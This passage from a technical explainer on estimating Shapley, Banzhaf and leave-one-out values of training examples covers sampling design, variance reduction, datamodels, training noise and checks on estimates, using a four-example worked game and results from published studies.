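where k runs from 1 to n − 1, and a and b are the values of m_s at s = k − 1 and s = k. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also gave the best sizes for pairs, D is smallest when g_k is proportional to √(a²/k + b²/(n − k)). For the Shapley value, a and b are both 1/n, so the best choice is

g_k proportional to 1/√(k(n − k)).

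With a large dataset, about a fifth of these draws contain less than a tenth of the examples and another fifth contain more than nine-tenths.

| Value | Best sizes to draw | Smallest D in a large dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | all subsets equally likely | 4 |
| Shapley | proportional to 1/√(k(n − k)) | π², about 9.9 |
| Leave-one-out | always n − 1 | n |

Reusing trained models doesn't help estimate the leave-one-out value, because a model trained on n − 1 examples gives information only about the missing one. Li and Yu prove that D stays bounded as n grows if the distribution of t has a bounded density, or if the average of 1/(t(1 − t)) is finite. At least one of these conditions holds for every weighted Banzhaf value with t strictly between 0 and 1, and for every Beta Shapley value with α and β both at least 1.

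For the Shapley value, the best distribution of subset sizes is only moderately better than the obvious alternatives. With 50,000 examples, drawing every size equally often gives a D of about 23, and so does the common choice of drawing size k with probability proportional to 1/(k(n − k)). The choice of distribution matters more when the same models are used to estimate several values. Li and Yu recommend the 1/√(k(n − k)) distribution for this, and it suits all the Beta Shapley values in that range. For the Banzhaf value, however, it gives a D of about 110 with 1,000 examples and 790 with 50,000, whereas drawing subsets uniformly would give 4.

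The calculation assumes that squared utility is about the same at every size. If the centred scores vary much more at some sizes, it's better to draw those sizes more often, in proportion to the root-mean-square score.

### How many models are needed

Li and colleagues prove that with the best sizes,

T = (4nDC²/ε²) × log(2/δ)

models are enough to keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here C is the largest possible magnitude of U, and the error is the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true lists of values. Li and Yu's earlier guarantee for one-sample-fits-all had log(8n²/δ) in place of log(2/δ). With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the new number is about seven times smaller. The improvement comes mostly from a better proof, which bounds the error of the whole list at once instead of adding up the chances of failure for each example.

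Researchers call this a linear rate because T grows in proportion to n when ε is fixed. But the values themselves usually shrink as n grows, so a fixed ε becomes looser relative to them. Suppose 1,000 examples contribute equally to raising U from 0 to 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.001. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 14 million models, yet guessing zero for every example has an error of only 0.03 and requires no training. Getting within 10% of the true list would require an ε of about 0.003, which raises the number of models to 14 billion.

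The same caution applies to Wang and Jia's guarantee for the largest error in any single Banzhaf value. The number of models it requires grows with log n, compared with n log n for pairs. The guarantee is very useful for finding a few examples with large effects, but it doesn't help much with ranking thousands of examples whose values are all smaller than ε.

The error also has a lower limit that doesn't depend on the utility. At t = 1/2, the squared Banzhaf values add up to at most four times the variance of U, so the total squared error of a difference in means is at least about n/T times the sum of squared values. An overall error of 10% therefore takes at least 100 models per example, or 5 million models for 50,000 examples.

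Worst-case rates are also a poor guide to which estimator will be more accurate on a given problem. One-sample-fits-all had the best proven rate for the Shapley value when Li and Yu published it, and it was the most accurate in their tests with small image classifiers. But in Witter and colleagues' feature-attribution tests, its squared error for Shapley values was about nine times that of WSL and 22 times that of WeightedSHAP, the two pair estimators. For Banzhaf values, it was more accurate than WSL, with a relative squared error of 0.053 against 0.155. The proofs allow for utilities that jump between their extremes from one subset to the next. The Shapley result is likely because many features added similar amounts to every subset, as C does, which favours pair estimators.

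A small pilot is more useful for planning. With T trained models, the standard error of every Banzhaf value is approximately 2/√T times the standard deviation of U, which can be estimated from a few dozen models trained on random halves of the data. If the standard deviation is 0.2, 10,000 models give a standard error of 0.004. That is small enough to identify an example worth 0.05, but far too large to distinguish a value of 0.0001 from zero.

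## Lowering the variance with regression, pairing and stratification

In the four-example game, subtracting the average utility from every score cut the single-subset estimator's variance for A1 from 1.74/T to 0.175/T, where T is the number of trained models. The average is a crude prediction of each score, and a more accurate one would leave less to estimate by sampling.

### Regression adjustment

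Witter and colleagues turn this idea into an estimator with four steps:

1. Fit a cheap function f that predicts U(R) from the list of examples in R. Each trained model supplies one data point.
2. Calculate every example's value exactly, using f in place of U.
3. Estimate every example's value for the remainder, U − f, with the usual single-subset weights.
4. Add the two results.

Values are linear in U, so an example's value for U is its value for f plus its value for U − f, however badly f predicts U. A good f lowers the variance, because the weights now multiply U − f and the variance depends on (U − f)² instead of U².

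Step 2 limits the choice of f. A linear f is easy, because adding example i to any subset changes f by the same coefficient, which is the example's value under any target distribution. Decision trees are harder, but fast methods already existed for a tree's Shapley and Banzhaf values, and Witter and colleagues found one for any target distribution in which subsets of the same size are equally likely.

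In the four-example game with t = 1/2, the best linear predictor of U is 0.3, plus 0.15 for each duplicate present, plus 0.2 if C is present. It is off by 0.3 when there are no duplicates and by 0.15 when there are one or three. Its mean squared error is 0.0225, while U itself has a variance of 0.049. Using this predictor as f lowers A1's variance to 4 × 0.0225/T = 0.09/T, about half the variance that remains after subtracting the mean. A tree that splits on whether any duplicate is present could predict U perfectly, which would leave no variance.

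### Cross-fitting

That calculation assumes that f was chosen before any sampling. In practice, training separate models just to fit f takes too much compute, so the same models must be used both to fit f and to estimate the remainder. A flexible tree can reproduce every score it was fitted to. The remainder is then zero for every trained model, so the correction is zero and the estimate depends entirely on f's predictions for subsets that no model was trained on. With a linear f and the Shapley value, the correction is always zero, and the result is the same as Leverage SHAP, an existing regression method that is biased.

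Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the trained models into k groups. For each group, the researcher fits f to the other groups' scores and uses only the held-out group to estimate the remainder. The final estimate is the average of the k results. Each f is independent of the models used to estimate its remainder, so each result is unbiased, and so is their average. The researcher has to fit f k times but doesn't have to train any extra models.

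Witter and colleagues compared the two versions, with k = 10, on 112 combinations of dataset and target distribution. When f was made of trees, cross-fitting gave the lower error in 90 of them, and skipping it typically made the error 1.8 times larger. When f was linear, cross-fitting gave the lower error in only 53, about half.

### Results, and whether they would carry over

Their main tests used eight datasets and 40n evaluations of U. With boosted trees as f, the average relative squared error for Shapley values was 0.000135, 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, the previous best. The trees had the lowest error on seven of the eight datasets, beating Leverage SHAP by a factor that ranged from about 1.1 on one dataset to 280 on another. A linear f did slightly worse than Leverage SHAP.

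The improvement was much larger for other targets. On datasets with at least 30 features, the error averaged over 12 values was 390 times lower than that of WeightedSHAP, the best earlier method. The utility in those tests came from a random forest, which is made of trees and so suits a tree-based f. But the error was still 243 times lower on smaller datasets, where the utility came from a neural network. Even a linear f had about 70 times less error than WeightedSHAP on the larger datasets.

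All these tests attribute a prediction to the model's input features, not to its training data. The gains would carry over only if f could predict the scores of models trained on new subsets, and it will probably do this less well. Training forty models for each of 50,000 examples would mean 2 million models, which would take 50 days at the rate Ilyas and colleagues achieved. With fewer models than examples, f has more inputs than data points to fit. Training noise also stays in the remainder, because no function of the subset can predict it.

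The researcher can easily check how well f predicts the scores by holding out some trained models and measuring what share of the variance in their scores f explains. If f explains 90%, the adjustment lowers the variance about as much as training ten times as many models would. If f explains 30%, the adjustment is equivalent to training about 1.4 times as many.

The proven guarantee doesn't help much with planning. With k = 10 and a 5% chance of failure, it requires at least 2,000 models per example just to keep the total squared error below a weighted average of (U − f)².

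### Adalina's running mean

Regression adjustment needs a record of which examples each model saw. Adalina, from Li and colleagues, subtracts only a constant and needs far less memory. It keeps three kinds of running average:

- for each example, the average of weight times score;
- for each example, the average weight;
- the average score.

At the end, it subtracts the product of the average score and the average weight from each example's estimate. This gives the same result as first subtracting the final mean from every score, but without storing any scores. For 50,000 examples, the averages take up less than a megabyte.

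The best constant is the average utility under the sampling distribution. For targets like the Shapley and Banzhaf values, estimating this average from the same T models adds a bias that shrinks the sampled part of each estimate by a fraction 1/T, or 0.01% with 10,000 models. Li and colleagues prove that the extra squared error from not knowing the average in advance falls as 1/T², so it soon becomes negligible.

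Adalina was tested on 12 datasets with between 32 and 3,072 input features, again attributing predictions to features. It did consistently well except on the Shapley value, where a method that subtracts a multiple of the subset's size was sometimes much better. The same is likely for training data when U is accuracy, because the Shapley value uses subsets of every size and accuracy usually rises with size. Subtracting a multiple of the size should matter less for Banzhaf values in a large dataset, where nearly all the subsets hold about half the data.

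### Pairing a subset with its complement

A researcher can train one model on a random subset R and the next on its complement, the examples that R leaves out. If the target gives R and its complement matching weights, as the Shapley and Banzhaf values do, every example gets a positive weight in one model and an equal negative weight in the other, so any constant in U cancels.

But two complementary subsets are less informative than two independent ones if their scores mostly repeat the same information. Li and colleagues give the exact condition for pairing to lower the total variance:

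n × D × (average of U(R) × U(complement)) + (sum of squared values) > 0,

where D is the mean squared weight. If the full and empty sets are handled separately, their part of the values is left out of the sum. The condition always holds when U can't be negative, as with accuracy, so pairing always improves on raw scores.

Raw scores are a weak baseline, however. To compare pairing with mean-subtracted scores, we replace the average product with the covariance between U(R) and U(complement). This covariance is often negative, because when R has the useful examples, its complement lacks them. In the four-example game at t = 1/2, the covariance is −0.0156 and the left-hand side is 16 × (−0.0156) + 0.1075 = −0.14, so pairing does worse than subtracting the mean. Adalina's correction can't improve a paired estimate either, because pairing has already cancelled the constant.

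Pairing is more useful after a linear adjustment. At t = 1/2, the largest errors left by a linear f often come from interactions between two examples. Two examples on the same side of the split in R are also on the same side in the complement, so this part of the error is the same in both models and cancels.

| Single-subset estimator, T models | Variance for A1 | Variance for C |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 1.74/T | 1.72/T |
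| Complements | 0.215/T | 0.18/T |
| Mean subtracted | 0.175/T | 0.158/T |
| Best linear f subtracted | 0.09/T | 0.09/T |
| Best linear f subtracted, complements | 0.045/T | 0.045/T |

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a similar method for random orders, which uses each order together with its reverse. A1 contributes 0.6 when it comes before both other duplicates. It can't do so in both an order and its reverse, so the two results tend to offset each other, and the variance of A1's estimate is half what two independent orders would give.

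### Regression as the estimator

A researcher can also skip the correction and report the coefficients of a linear f as the values. Ilyas and colleagues call such a function a linear datamodel:

f(R) = θ₀ + Σ θ_i x_i,

where x_i is 1 if example i is in R and 0 otherwise. It may seem that the coefficients mean something only if U really is linear. But when each example enters R independently at rate t, the inputs are uncorrelated, and the best-fitting coefficient for each example is

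θ_i = covariance of x_i and U / variance of x_i.

The covariance between x_i and the score is t(1 − t) times the difference between the average score with i and the average score without it. Dividing by the variance of x_i, which is also t(1 − t), leaves the difference in average scores, which is i's weighted Banzhaf value at rate t. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves this for any t strictly between 0 and 1, and shows that the regression's remaining error comes entirely from interactions between two or more examples.

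With unlimited models, least squares therefore gives the same answer as a simple difference in means. With a limited number, it can be more precise because it corrects for chance imbalances. If the models that contain A1 happen to contain C more often than the others, a difference in means attributes some of C's effect to A1. Regression removes most of this error. The variance for A1 is roughly 0.09/(T − 4). In general, fitting n coefficients replaces T in the variance with about T − n, so least squares works well with many more models than examples and badly with only slightly more. With fewer models than examples, it has no unique solution.

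This works exactly only if each example is included independently, but Ilyas and colleagues drew subsets containing a fixed share of the data. Suppose every subset in the four-example game has two examples. Then U is 0.6 for two duplicates and 0.8 for a duplicate with C. Coefficients of 0 for the duplicates and 0.2 for C fit perfectly with a constant of 0.6, but so do 0.1 and 0.3 with a constant of 0.4. The data determine only the differences between coefficients, so the ranking of examples is unaffected, but the sign of a small coefficient may be meaningless. *DataMIL* (2025), which uses datamodels to choose training data for robots, avoids the problem by including each example independently with probability 1/2.

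Linear datamodels can predict model behaviour surprisingly well. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, six times the number of training images. They measured behaviour by the margin, the score for the correct label minus the highest score for any other. On new subsets, the datamodels' predictions correlated above 0.99 with the average margins of models trained on those subsets.

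Saunshi and colleagues found a way to estimate how well a linear datamodel would fit without fitting one. They train models on pairs of partly overlapping subsets and measure how similar the results are. The number of models needed doesn't grow with the number of training examples. Across 1,000 test images, the fit was good when the model was confidently right or wrong and worse near the decision boundary. This is a drawback because people often want explanations for those borderline predictions.

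Their error bound is relative to the mean square of U, including its constant part, so a large average can make the fit look better than it is. In the four-example game, the linear predictor's error is 5% of the mean squared utility but 46% of the variance. The 46% determines how much regression improves on subtracting the mean.

### LASSO, when only a few examples matter

LASSO regression adds a penalty to the mean squared error, equal to λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty sets small coefficients to exactly zero, so LASSO can fit more coefficients than there are models. Ilyas and colleagues used it for their datamodels, choosing λ separately for each image by testing the fit on held-out models.

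Lin and colleagues use LASSO to estimate the AME, which averages over several inclusion rates. Mixing rates makes the inputs correlated, because one example's presence makes it more likely that the model was drawn at a high rate, such as 0.8, where most other examples are present too. They remove this correlation by coding presence as 1/(t√v) and absence as −1/((1 − t)√v), where t is the inclusion rate and v is the average of 1/(t(1 − t)) over the rates, so that each input averages zero at every rate. Multiplying the coefficients by √v gives the AMEs.

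If only k of the n examples have a nonzero AME, the number of models needed for a given accuracy is of order k log n, but the constant multiplier matters in practice. In experiments that planted 50 poisoned images among 50,000, Lin and colleagues trained 16 or 24 times k log₂ n models. That is about 12,500 or 18,700, still well below one model per example.

The saving disappears when influence is spread widely. With the same multiplier of 16, 5,000 influential examples would require about 1.25 million models. With too few models, LASSO tends to keep the largest effects and drop the rest, even if the rest matter more in total. At a single rate t, the penalty moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/(2t(1 − t)), according to Saunshi and colleagues' formula. In the four-example game with t = 1/2 and λ = 0.08, this shift of 0.16 reduces C's coefficient from 0.2 to 0.04 and each duplicate's from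 0.15 to 0, although the model would lose 0.6 without the duplicates. Training more models wouldn't change this unless λ were also reduced.

Lin and colleagues' theory allows for approximate sparsity, where a few examples account for most of the result and many others have small effects, but they suggest that it likely reduced LASSO's accuracy in a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. LASSO was accurate with few models, but with more than 50 models per example its error was slightly larger than that of Kernel SHAP, another regression method.

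Using the LASSO fit as f in a cross-fitted adjustment would remove the bias, but it would also give a noisy estimate to every example whose value LASSO had set to zero. Keeping the zeros is better for finding a few influential examples. The unbiased version is safer for adding up the values of a large group, because many small biases in the same direction don't cancel.

Bias also matters if the estimates are used to train another model. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to predict an example's value from the example itself. The training labels are noisy estimates that take little compute. The paper shows that unbiased noise only slows the learning, whereas bias makes the network learn the wrong values. A datamodel can't value new examples this way because each of its coefficients belongs to one example.

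### Stratifying by subset size

Stratified sampling fixes the number of draws at each subset size instead of leaving it to chance. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) applied it to the Shapley value and noted that the gain is greater when the sizes differ more from one another. If the researcher draws K_s subset pairs of size s, the variance formula for WeightedSHAP becomes

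Σ m_s² × v_s/K_s,

where v_s is again the variance of i's contributions at size s. For a fixed total, this is smallest when K_s is proportional to m_s√v_s, a rule called Neyman allocation. The best sampler for randomly drawn sizes used the root-mean-square contribution instead. The difference is that a large but constant contribution needs only one draw here.

A1 always contributes 0.6 to the empty set and nothing to subsets of size 2 or 3, so one draw at each of these sizes is enough and the rest can go to size 1. The variance of A1's estimated Shapley value is then about 0.005 per pair, compared with 0.02 when each size gets the same number of draws and 0.08 with ordinary random sampling.

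Since v_s is unknown, Wu and colleagues make the number of draws at size s proportional to (s + 1)ᵃ and recommend values of a between −1 and −1/2, which give small subsets more draws. They valued 100 examples from each of nine datasets with logistic regression, using 150 contributions per example. Averaged over the datasets, the variance was 66 millionths for permutation sampling, 3.3 millionths for equal numbers of draws at each size, and 2.1 millionths for a = −1. Most of the reduction therefore came from stratifying by size rather than from varying the number of draws. The comparison somewhat favours the stratified methods, because they trained a separate pair of models for each contribution and so needed about 30,000 trainings, while permutation sampling needed about 15,000.

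A size with no draws contributes zero to the estimate and so biases it. With 100 examples, 150 draws and a = −1, the formula gives less than one draw to each of the 72 largest sizes, so the rounding rule is important. The published rule takes the smaller of 1 and the rounded-down number. It was probably meant to take the larger, which would guarantee at least one draw per size. With tens of thousands of examples, even one draw per size takes too much computation, and the researcher has to group neighbouring sizes into bands.

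appliedAI, the organisation behind pyDVL, objects in a review of the method that the total number of draws must be known in advance, which is rare in practice. It also points out that Wu and colleagues published no code and didn't test whether the rankings are stable. *Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases* (2025) describes adaptive methods, which estimate the variances during sampling and adjust the remaining draws. These methods still need several draws at every subset size, or contributions that are rarely nonzero can look like a constant zero.

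### Leaving out examples that can't matter

*Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of examples in the game. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a test point from the most similar training examples, so distant ones may have no effect. The method gives each test point a support set of the training examples that can influence it and computes Shapley values within that set. For a decision tree, the support set contains the training examples that reach the same part of the tree as the test point. For a neural network, Yang and colleagues suggest using the nearest examples in the network's internal representation.

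If examples outside the support never affect the score, the local values equal the ordinary Shapley values. Otherwise, the error is at most half the total amount by which outside examples can change i's contribution. The factor is one half because any given outside example precedes i in half of all orders. In the four-example game, leaving A3 out of the support raises A1's Shapley value from 0.2 to 0.3. A3 can change A1's contribution by up to 0.6, so the bound is 0.3, and the actual error is 0.1.

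The supports of different test points overlap, so Yang and colleagues train on each distinct subset only once. They assign it to the first test point whose support contains it and reuse the model for the others. They state that their sampling version, LSMR-A, is unbiased for the local values, but with the weights in the published algorithm this is true only when all the supports are the same size. Suppose the first test point has a support of four examples and another has a support of two. A particular one-example subset in both supports is drawn with probability 1/20, but the second test point's weight is calculated as if the probability were 1/6, so on average the subset counts for only 30% of what it should. An importance weight of (1/6)/(1/20) = 10/3 would correct this.

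With a weighted nearest-neighbour classifier, LSMR-A reduced the number of training runs from 1,126 million to 0.9 million. Restricting the game to the supports cut the number by a factor of about 125, and reuse cut it by another factor of 10. The correlation with ordinary Shapley values was 0.839. Increasing the support from one example to 20 raised the correlation from 0.443 to 0.901. Across four types of model, the correlations ranged from 0.516 to 0.839, with a graph neural network among the weaker cases.

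Large networks trained from scratch are a harder case. The local utility is the score of a model trained only on examples from the support, and a network trained on just 20 photographs can recognise very little. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can be poor when every example affects shared parameters. They recommend enlarging the support, although this saves less computation.

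### Choosing a method

| Method | Main assumption | Bias | Memory | Suitable case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression adjustment with cross-fitting | f predicts scores on unseen subsets | None | A record of every subset and score, plus f | Many models per example and a predictable utility |
| Adalina | Subtracting a constant removes much of U² | About 1/T of the sampled part, for Shapley and Banzhaf | Two running averages per example | A large dataset with limited memory |
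| Complement pairing | Symmetric target, and complements that cancel more variance than they add | None | One running average per example | After a linear adjustment, or when raw scores have a large constant part |
| Linear datamodel by least squares | Independent inclusion at one rate, with many more models than examples | Negligible with many models | About n² numbers, or 20 gigabytes for 50,000 examples | Valuing every example at a fixed rate |
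| LASSO | A few examples account for most of the effect | Towards zero | A record of every subset and score | Tracing a prediction to a handful of examples |
| Stratified pairs | Contributions differ between subset sizes | None if every size has a draw | One average per size, valuing one example at a time | A small dataset, or a few examples of interest |
| Local Shapley | Examples outside a known support barely matter | Up to half the total outside interaction | The support sets and the scores of distinct subsets | Nearest-neighbour classifiers and similar local models |

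## Allowing for training noise and checking an estimate

The variance formulas so far treat U(S) as a fixed number, but a neural network usually gets a slightly different score each time someone trains it on the same data. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, and parallel hardware doesn't always add numbers in the same order. An estimated value therefore contains error from both the choice of subsets and the training noise within each run.

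*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) treats each observed score as the average over all possible runs on that subset, plus noise with mean zero. From here on, U(S) means the average over runs. The noise adds variance to the pair estimator but no bias.

### How the weights amplify noise

Suppose the noise has variance σ² in every run and is independent between runs. The difference between the two scores in a pair then has a noise variance of 2σ². Multiplying the difference by ω_s multiplies this variance by ω_s², and averaging over the sampler's draws gives

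extra variance of one weighted pair = 2σ² × mean squared weight.

In the four-example game, noise with σ = 0.01 would raise the variance for A1's Shapley value only from 0.08 to 0.0802 under direct sampling. But one example among thousands rarely changes a score by 0.6, and when contributions are tiny, nearly all of the variance can be noise.

This also changes how often to draw each subset size. The best r_s is now proportional to m_s√(q_s + 2σ²). If 2σ² is far larger than every q_s, the best r_s is almost exactly the target distribution. Drawing small subsets more often is worthwhile only if the contributions there are large relative to the noise.

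### A training budget

Suppose σ = 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy, and an example's true value is 0.0001. A researcher who wants a standard error of half that value needs a variance of 0.00005². Each unweighted pair has a noise variance of 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002, so the number of pairs is

0.0002/0.00005² = 80,000.

That means 160,000 trainings for one example, or four days at the rate Ilyas and colleagues achieved. If the mean squared weight is 2.8, as it is when a researcher with 24 examples draws all subset sizes equally often and reweights to the Banzhaf value, the number of pairs rises to about 224,000. Both figures are minimums because they leave out the variance from the choice of subsets. A standard error of half the effect is only enough to say that the effect probably isn't zero.

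Reusing models across examples greatly reduces the number that must be trained. With T models trained on random halves of the data, training noise adds 4σ²/T to the variance of each Banzhaf value, the same amount that T/2 pairs of models would add for a single example. So 160,000 models reduce the noise for every example to the level that 80,000 pairs would reach for one, although variation between subsets still adds to the error.

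### Sharing a random seed within a pair

If the noise in the two runs of a pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ) instead of 2σ². A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the number of pairs needed from 80,000 to 8,000. Researchers try to create this correlation by giving both runs the same random choices.

Setting the same seed is not enough, because shuffling 999 examples gives a different order from shuffling 1,000. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on attribution for large models, describes a more careful procedure for checking leave-one-out values. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained GPT2-small, a small language model, once on all the data and once without each of 50 chosen examples, for 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared their starting weights and their batches. Removing an example shrank its batch from eight examples to seven and left the later batches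 unchanged. The researchers also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

Sharing the starting weights may matter most. In tests on small image datasets, *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found less noise in attributions when only the batches varied than when the starting weights varied.

Sharing a seed helps only while the two runs stay similar. Training can amplify a small early difference until the final models have little in common, and then ρ is near zero and sharing the seed does not help. A researcher can check whether it helps by training a few dozen pairs with shared seeds and a few dozen without, then comparing the variances of the differences within pairs. Each pair should still get a new seed, because using one seed for the whole study would estimate the values for that seed alone.

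### New subsets or repeated runs

Let V be the variance of the weighted contributions without noise, and N the variance that noise adds when each pair is trained once. If a researcher draws K pairs and trains each one m times, the variance of the estimate is

(V + N/m)/K.

The total number of trainings is 2Km, so for a fixed total the variance is proportional to mV + N, which is smallest when m = 1. It's therefore better to train on new subsets than to repeat training on the same ones. If V and N are equal, training every pair five times gives three times the variance of training five times as many pairs once each.

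An average over thousands of subsets also averages out the training noise, so it doesn't need an accurate score for each subset. Measuring any one subset's average score accurately takes several training runs, which, as Wang and Jia point out, adds a lot of computation.

Repeated runs are still useful in a few cases. The leave-one-out value has only one subset pair, so there are no new subsets to draw. If preparing a pair takes h times as long as training on it once, the best number of repeats is about √(hN/V). Repeats are also the simplest way to measure σ². If we train on each of a few dozen subsets twice, half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates σ².

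### Which values keep their ranking under noise

Wang and Jia looked for the semivalue whose ranking of examples is most robust to noise, instead of trying to reduce the noise. They call two examples τ-distinguishable if, at every subset size, adding the first gives an average score at least τ higher than adding the second. A semivalue's safety margin is the smallest change to the utilities that could reverse its ranking of such a pair, measured as a Euclidean distance over all 2ⁿ subsets.

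| Value | Safety margin | With n = 4 | With n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | τ | τ | τ |
| Shapley | τ(n − 1)/√(Σ 1/(n−2 choose k)), with k from 0 to n − 2 | 1.9τ | 16τ |
| Banzhaf | τ × 2^(n/2 − 1) | 2τ | 2,048τ |

They prove that no semivalue has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value. An adversary does the most damage by changing the scores of the subsets with the most weight, and the Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally.

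The margin of 2,048τ is less generous than it sounds, because noise accumulates over subsets. With 24 examples, independent noise with standard deviation σ on all 16.8 million utilities has a total size of about 4,096σ, so the guarantee holds only while σ is below about τ/2. The guarantee also applies only to values computed from every subset. When a researcher samples K pairs directly from the target distribution, independent noise adds 2σ²/K to the variance of the estimate for every semivalue, so the Banzhaf value has no advantage in that respect.

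In Wang and Jia's CIFAR-10 experiment with five random seeds, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. Wang and Jia acknowledge that the results depend partly on the estimators. Both estimators used 50,000 subsets drawn from 2,000 images, but the Shapley estimator used random orders, which gave each image about 25 contributions and a noise variance of about 2σ²/25. The Banzhaf estimator used all 50,000 models for every image, so its noise variance was about 4σ²/50,000, a thousand times lower. All five rankings also came from the same subsets, so they would probably agree less if each had used new ones.

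The estimator doesn't fully explain why the Banzhaf value's ranking is stable. When Wang and Jia computed exact values for ten synthetic points and added artificial noise, the Banzhaf value still had the most stable ranking, according to Li and Yu.

Stable rankings were not always more useful. When Wang and Jia used the values to decide how often to show each example during training, the Banzhaf value gave the best or equal-best accuracy on 11 of 13 datasets. It was best at finding mislabelled examples on only six, and its average F1 score was 0.33, slightly below the Shapley value's 0.35.

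Li and Yu later showed that the Banzhaf value is the most robust choice only for some kinds of noise. In their model, the covariance between the noise on two subsets is a product with one factor per example: a if the example is in neither subset, b if it is in both, and c if it is in exactly one. They prove that if c is smaller than both a and b, the most robust semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value with inclusion rate

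t = (a − c)/(a + b − 2c).

Robustness here is defined by how spread out the noisy values can be in the worst case. If a = b, the best rate is 1/2, which gives the ordinary Banzhaf value. If a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0, each missing example triples the noise variance, and the best rate rises to 0.75 because larger subsets are less noisy.

In tests on 20 classification datasets, a rate other than 1/2 gave the most consistent rankings on 19. The best rates ranged from 0 to 0.85. On a dataset called gas, the average correlation between rankings was 0.959 at t = 0.05 and 0.729 at t = 0.5, but on covertype the best rate only improved it from 0.832 to 0.840. Li and Yu chose the best of 21 rates for each dataset after seeing the results, which makes those rates look somewhat better than they are. They could fit their noise model only to tiny datasets, so it doesn't yet give users a way to choose the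 rate in advance.

The most consistent ranking was again not the most useful one. On the 2dplanes dataset, t = 0.8 gave the most consistent ranking, but t = 0.05 was best for finding wrong labels. A stable ranking is therefore not enough reason to choose a value of t.

### When the noise is part of the question

Averaging over runs discards information about how much scores vary between runs, which may matter. Suppose a model always scores 0.80 when trained with a certain example, but scores 0.70 or 0.90 with equal probability when trained without it. The example has no effect on the average score, but removing it makes the score much less predictable.

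*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as the difference between the distribution of results from training with the example and the distribution from training without it. This difference can be measured as a difference in mean, a difference in variance, or a Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution must move to become the other. In the case above, the difference in mean is 0, the difference in variance is 0.01, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.1.

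In a small regression task, removing the example with the greatest Wasserstein influence changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. A different example had the most influence on the mean. With MNIST digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used fast approximations, instead of retraining without each image, to predict which images they could remove to make the results vary less while barely changing their mean. Retraining confirmed the prediction.

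Mlodozeniec and colleagues also defend leave-one-out values, which they describe as noisy rather than broken. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that retraining noise often overshadows the effect of removing one example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues see that as a reason to use many more runs, since a small change in a distribution is still a real change. But more runs would not fix the problem with duplicates, because A1's leave-one-out value is exactly zero even without noise.

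The same idea can extend to random subsets by defining U(S) as the variance of the score between runs. The advice against repeated runs then no longer applies, because estimating a variance takes at least two runs on each subset.

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) treats influence as a statistical test of how easily someone could tell from the results whether training included the example. In the paper's case of two suspect examples, deleting the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while deleting the second raises it by 1 point with probability 0.1, so the average gains are equal. Someone who will retrain once can count on a gain only by deleting the first, but someone who will train 20 models and keep the best should delete the second, because there is an 88% chance that at least one model gains the full point.

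In general, the answer is a curve showing the rate of missed detections for each rate of false alarms, and two such curves can cross. Panda and colleagues argue that training consists of so many similar steps that the curve approaches the one for two normal distributions with equal spread. A single number μ, the distance between their means in standard deviations, then describes the influence. At μ = 3, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the deletion about 91% of the time.

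Measuring μ by retraining would take hundreds of runs. The f-INE algorithm instead takes measurements throughout one run and trains a second model alongside to cancel shared trends. At each checkpoint, it takes two random batches, one with the example and one without, and compares how well their gradients align with the gradient of the test case.

Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, on a set of instructions, 50 of which were written to make it more negative about Joe Biden. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of those 50, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities. Across three training runs, the relative variation in f-INE's scores was 64% lower. But on mislabelled MNIST digits, f-INE did almost exactly as well as an older gradient method.

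These results are encouraging for finding poisoned data, but μ is not a semivalue. It measures influence on training with all the other data, as the leave-one-out value does. Checkpoints from a single run are also only a proxy for independent runs. Panda and colleagues attribute the detection of one subtly biased instruction to a long tail in its gradient similarities, which does not fit well with a theory based on normal distributions.

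### Checking an estimate

Five checks can be run on almost any set of estimates. The first needs only the weights.

1. Calculate the average weight, which should be close to 1, and the effective sample size.
2. Find the largest draw's share of the estimate, by dividing its weighted result (ignoring the sign) by the sum over all draws. If one draw in 10,000 supplies 20% of the total, the estimate depends on that one result and its noise.
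3. Calculate standard errors by resampling whole training runs. Draw runs with replacement until there are as many as before, recompute every value, and repeat a few hundred times. The standard deviation of each value is its standard error. Both members of a pair must stay together, as must all the models from one random order and all repeats on one subset.
4. Split the runs into two halves with different subsets and seeds, and compare their values. If the halves have a correlation of r, two estimates of the full size would have a correlation of about 2r/(1 + r). A correlation of 0.5 between halves thus implies about 0.67.
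5. Include examples whose value is known to be zero. For a single-subset estimator, flip a coin for each model, record the result as if it showed the presence of an extra example, and never train on that example. A few hundred such columns require no extra training, and the spread of their estimates shows how large a value can appear by chance.

For pairs, the equivalent of the last check is to train twice on the same subset with different seeds. With the same seed, the two scores should be identical, and any difference comes from the hardware or software.

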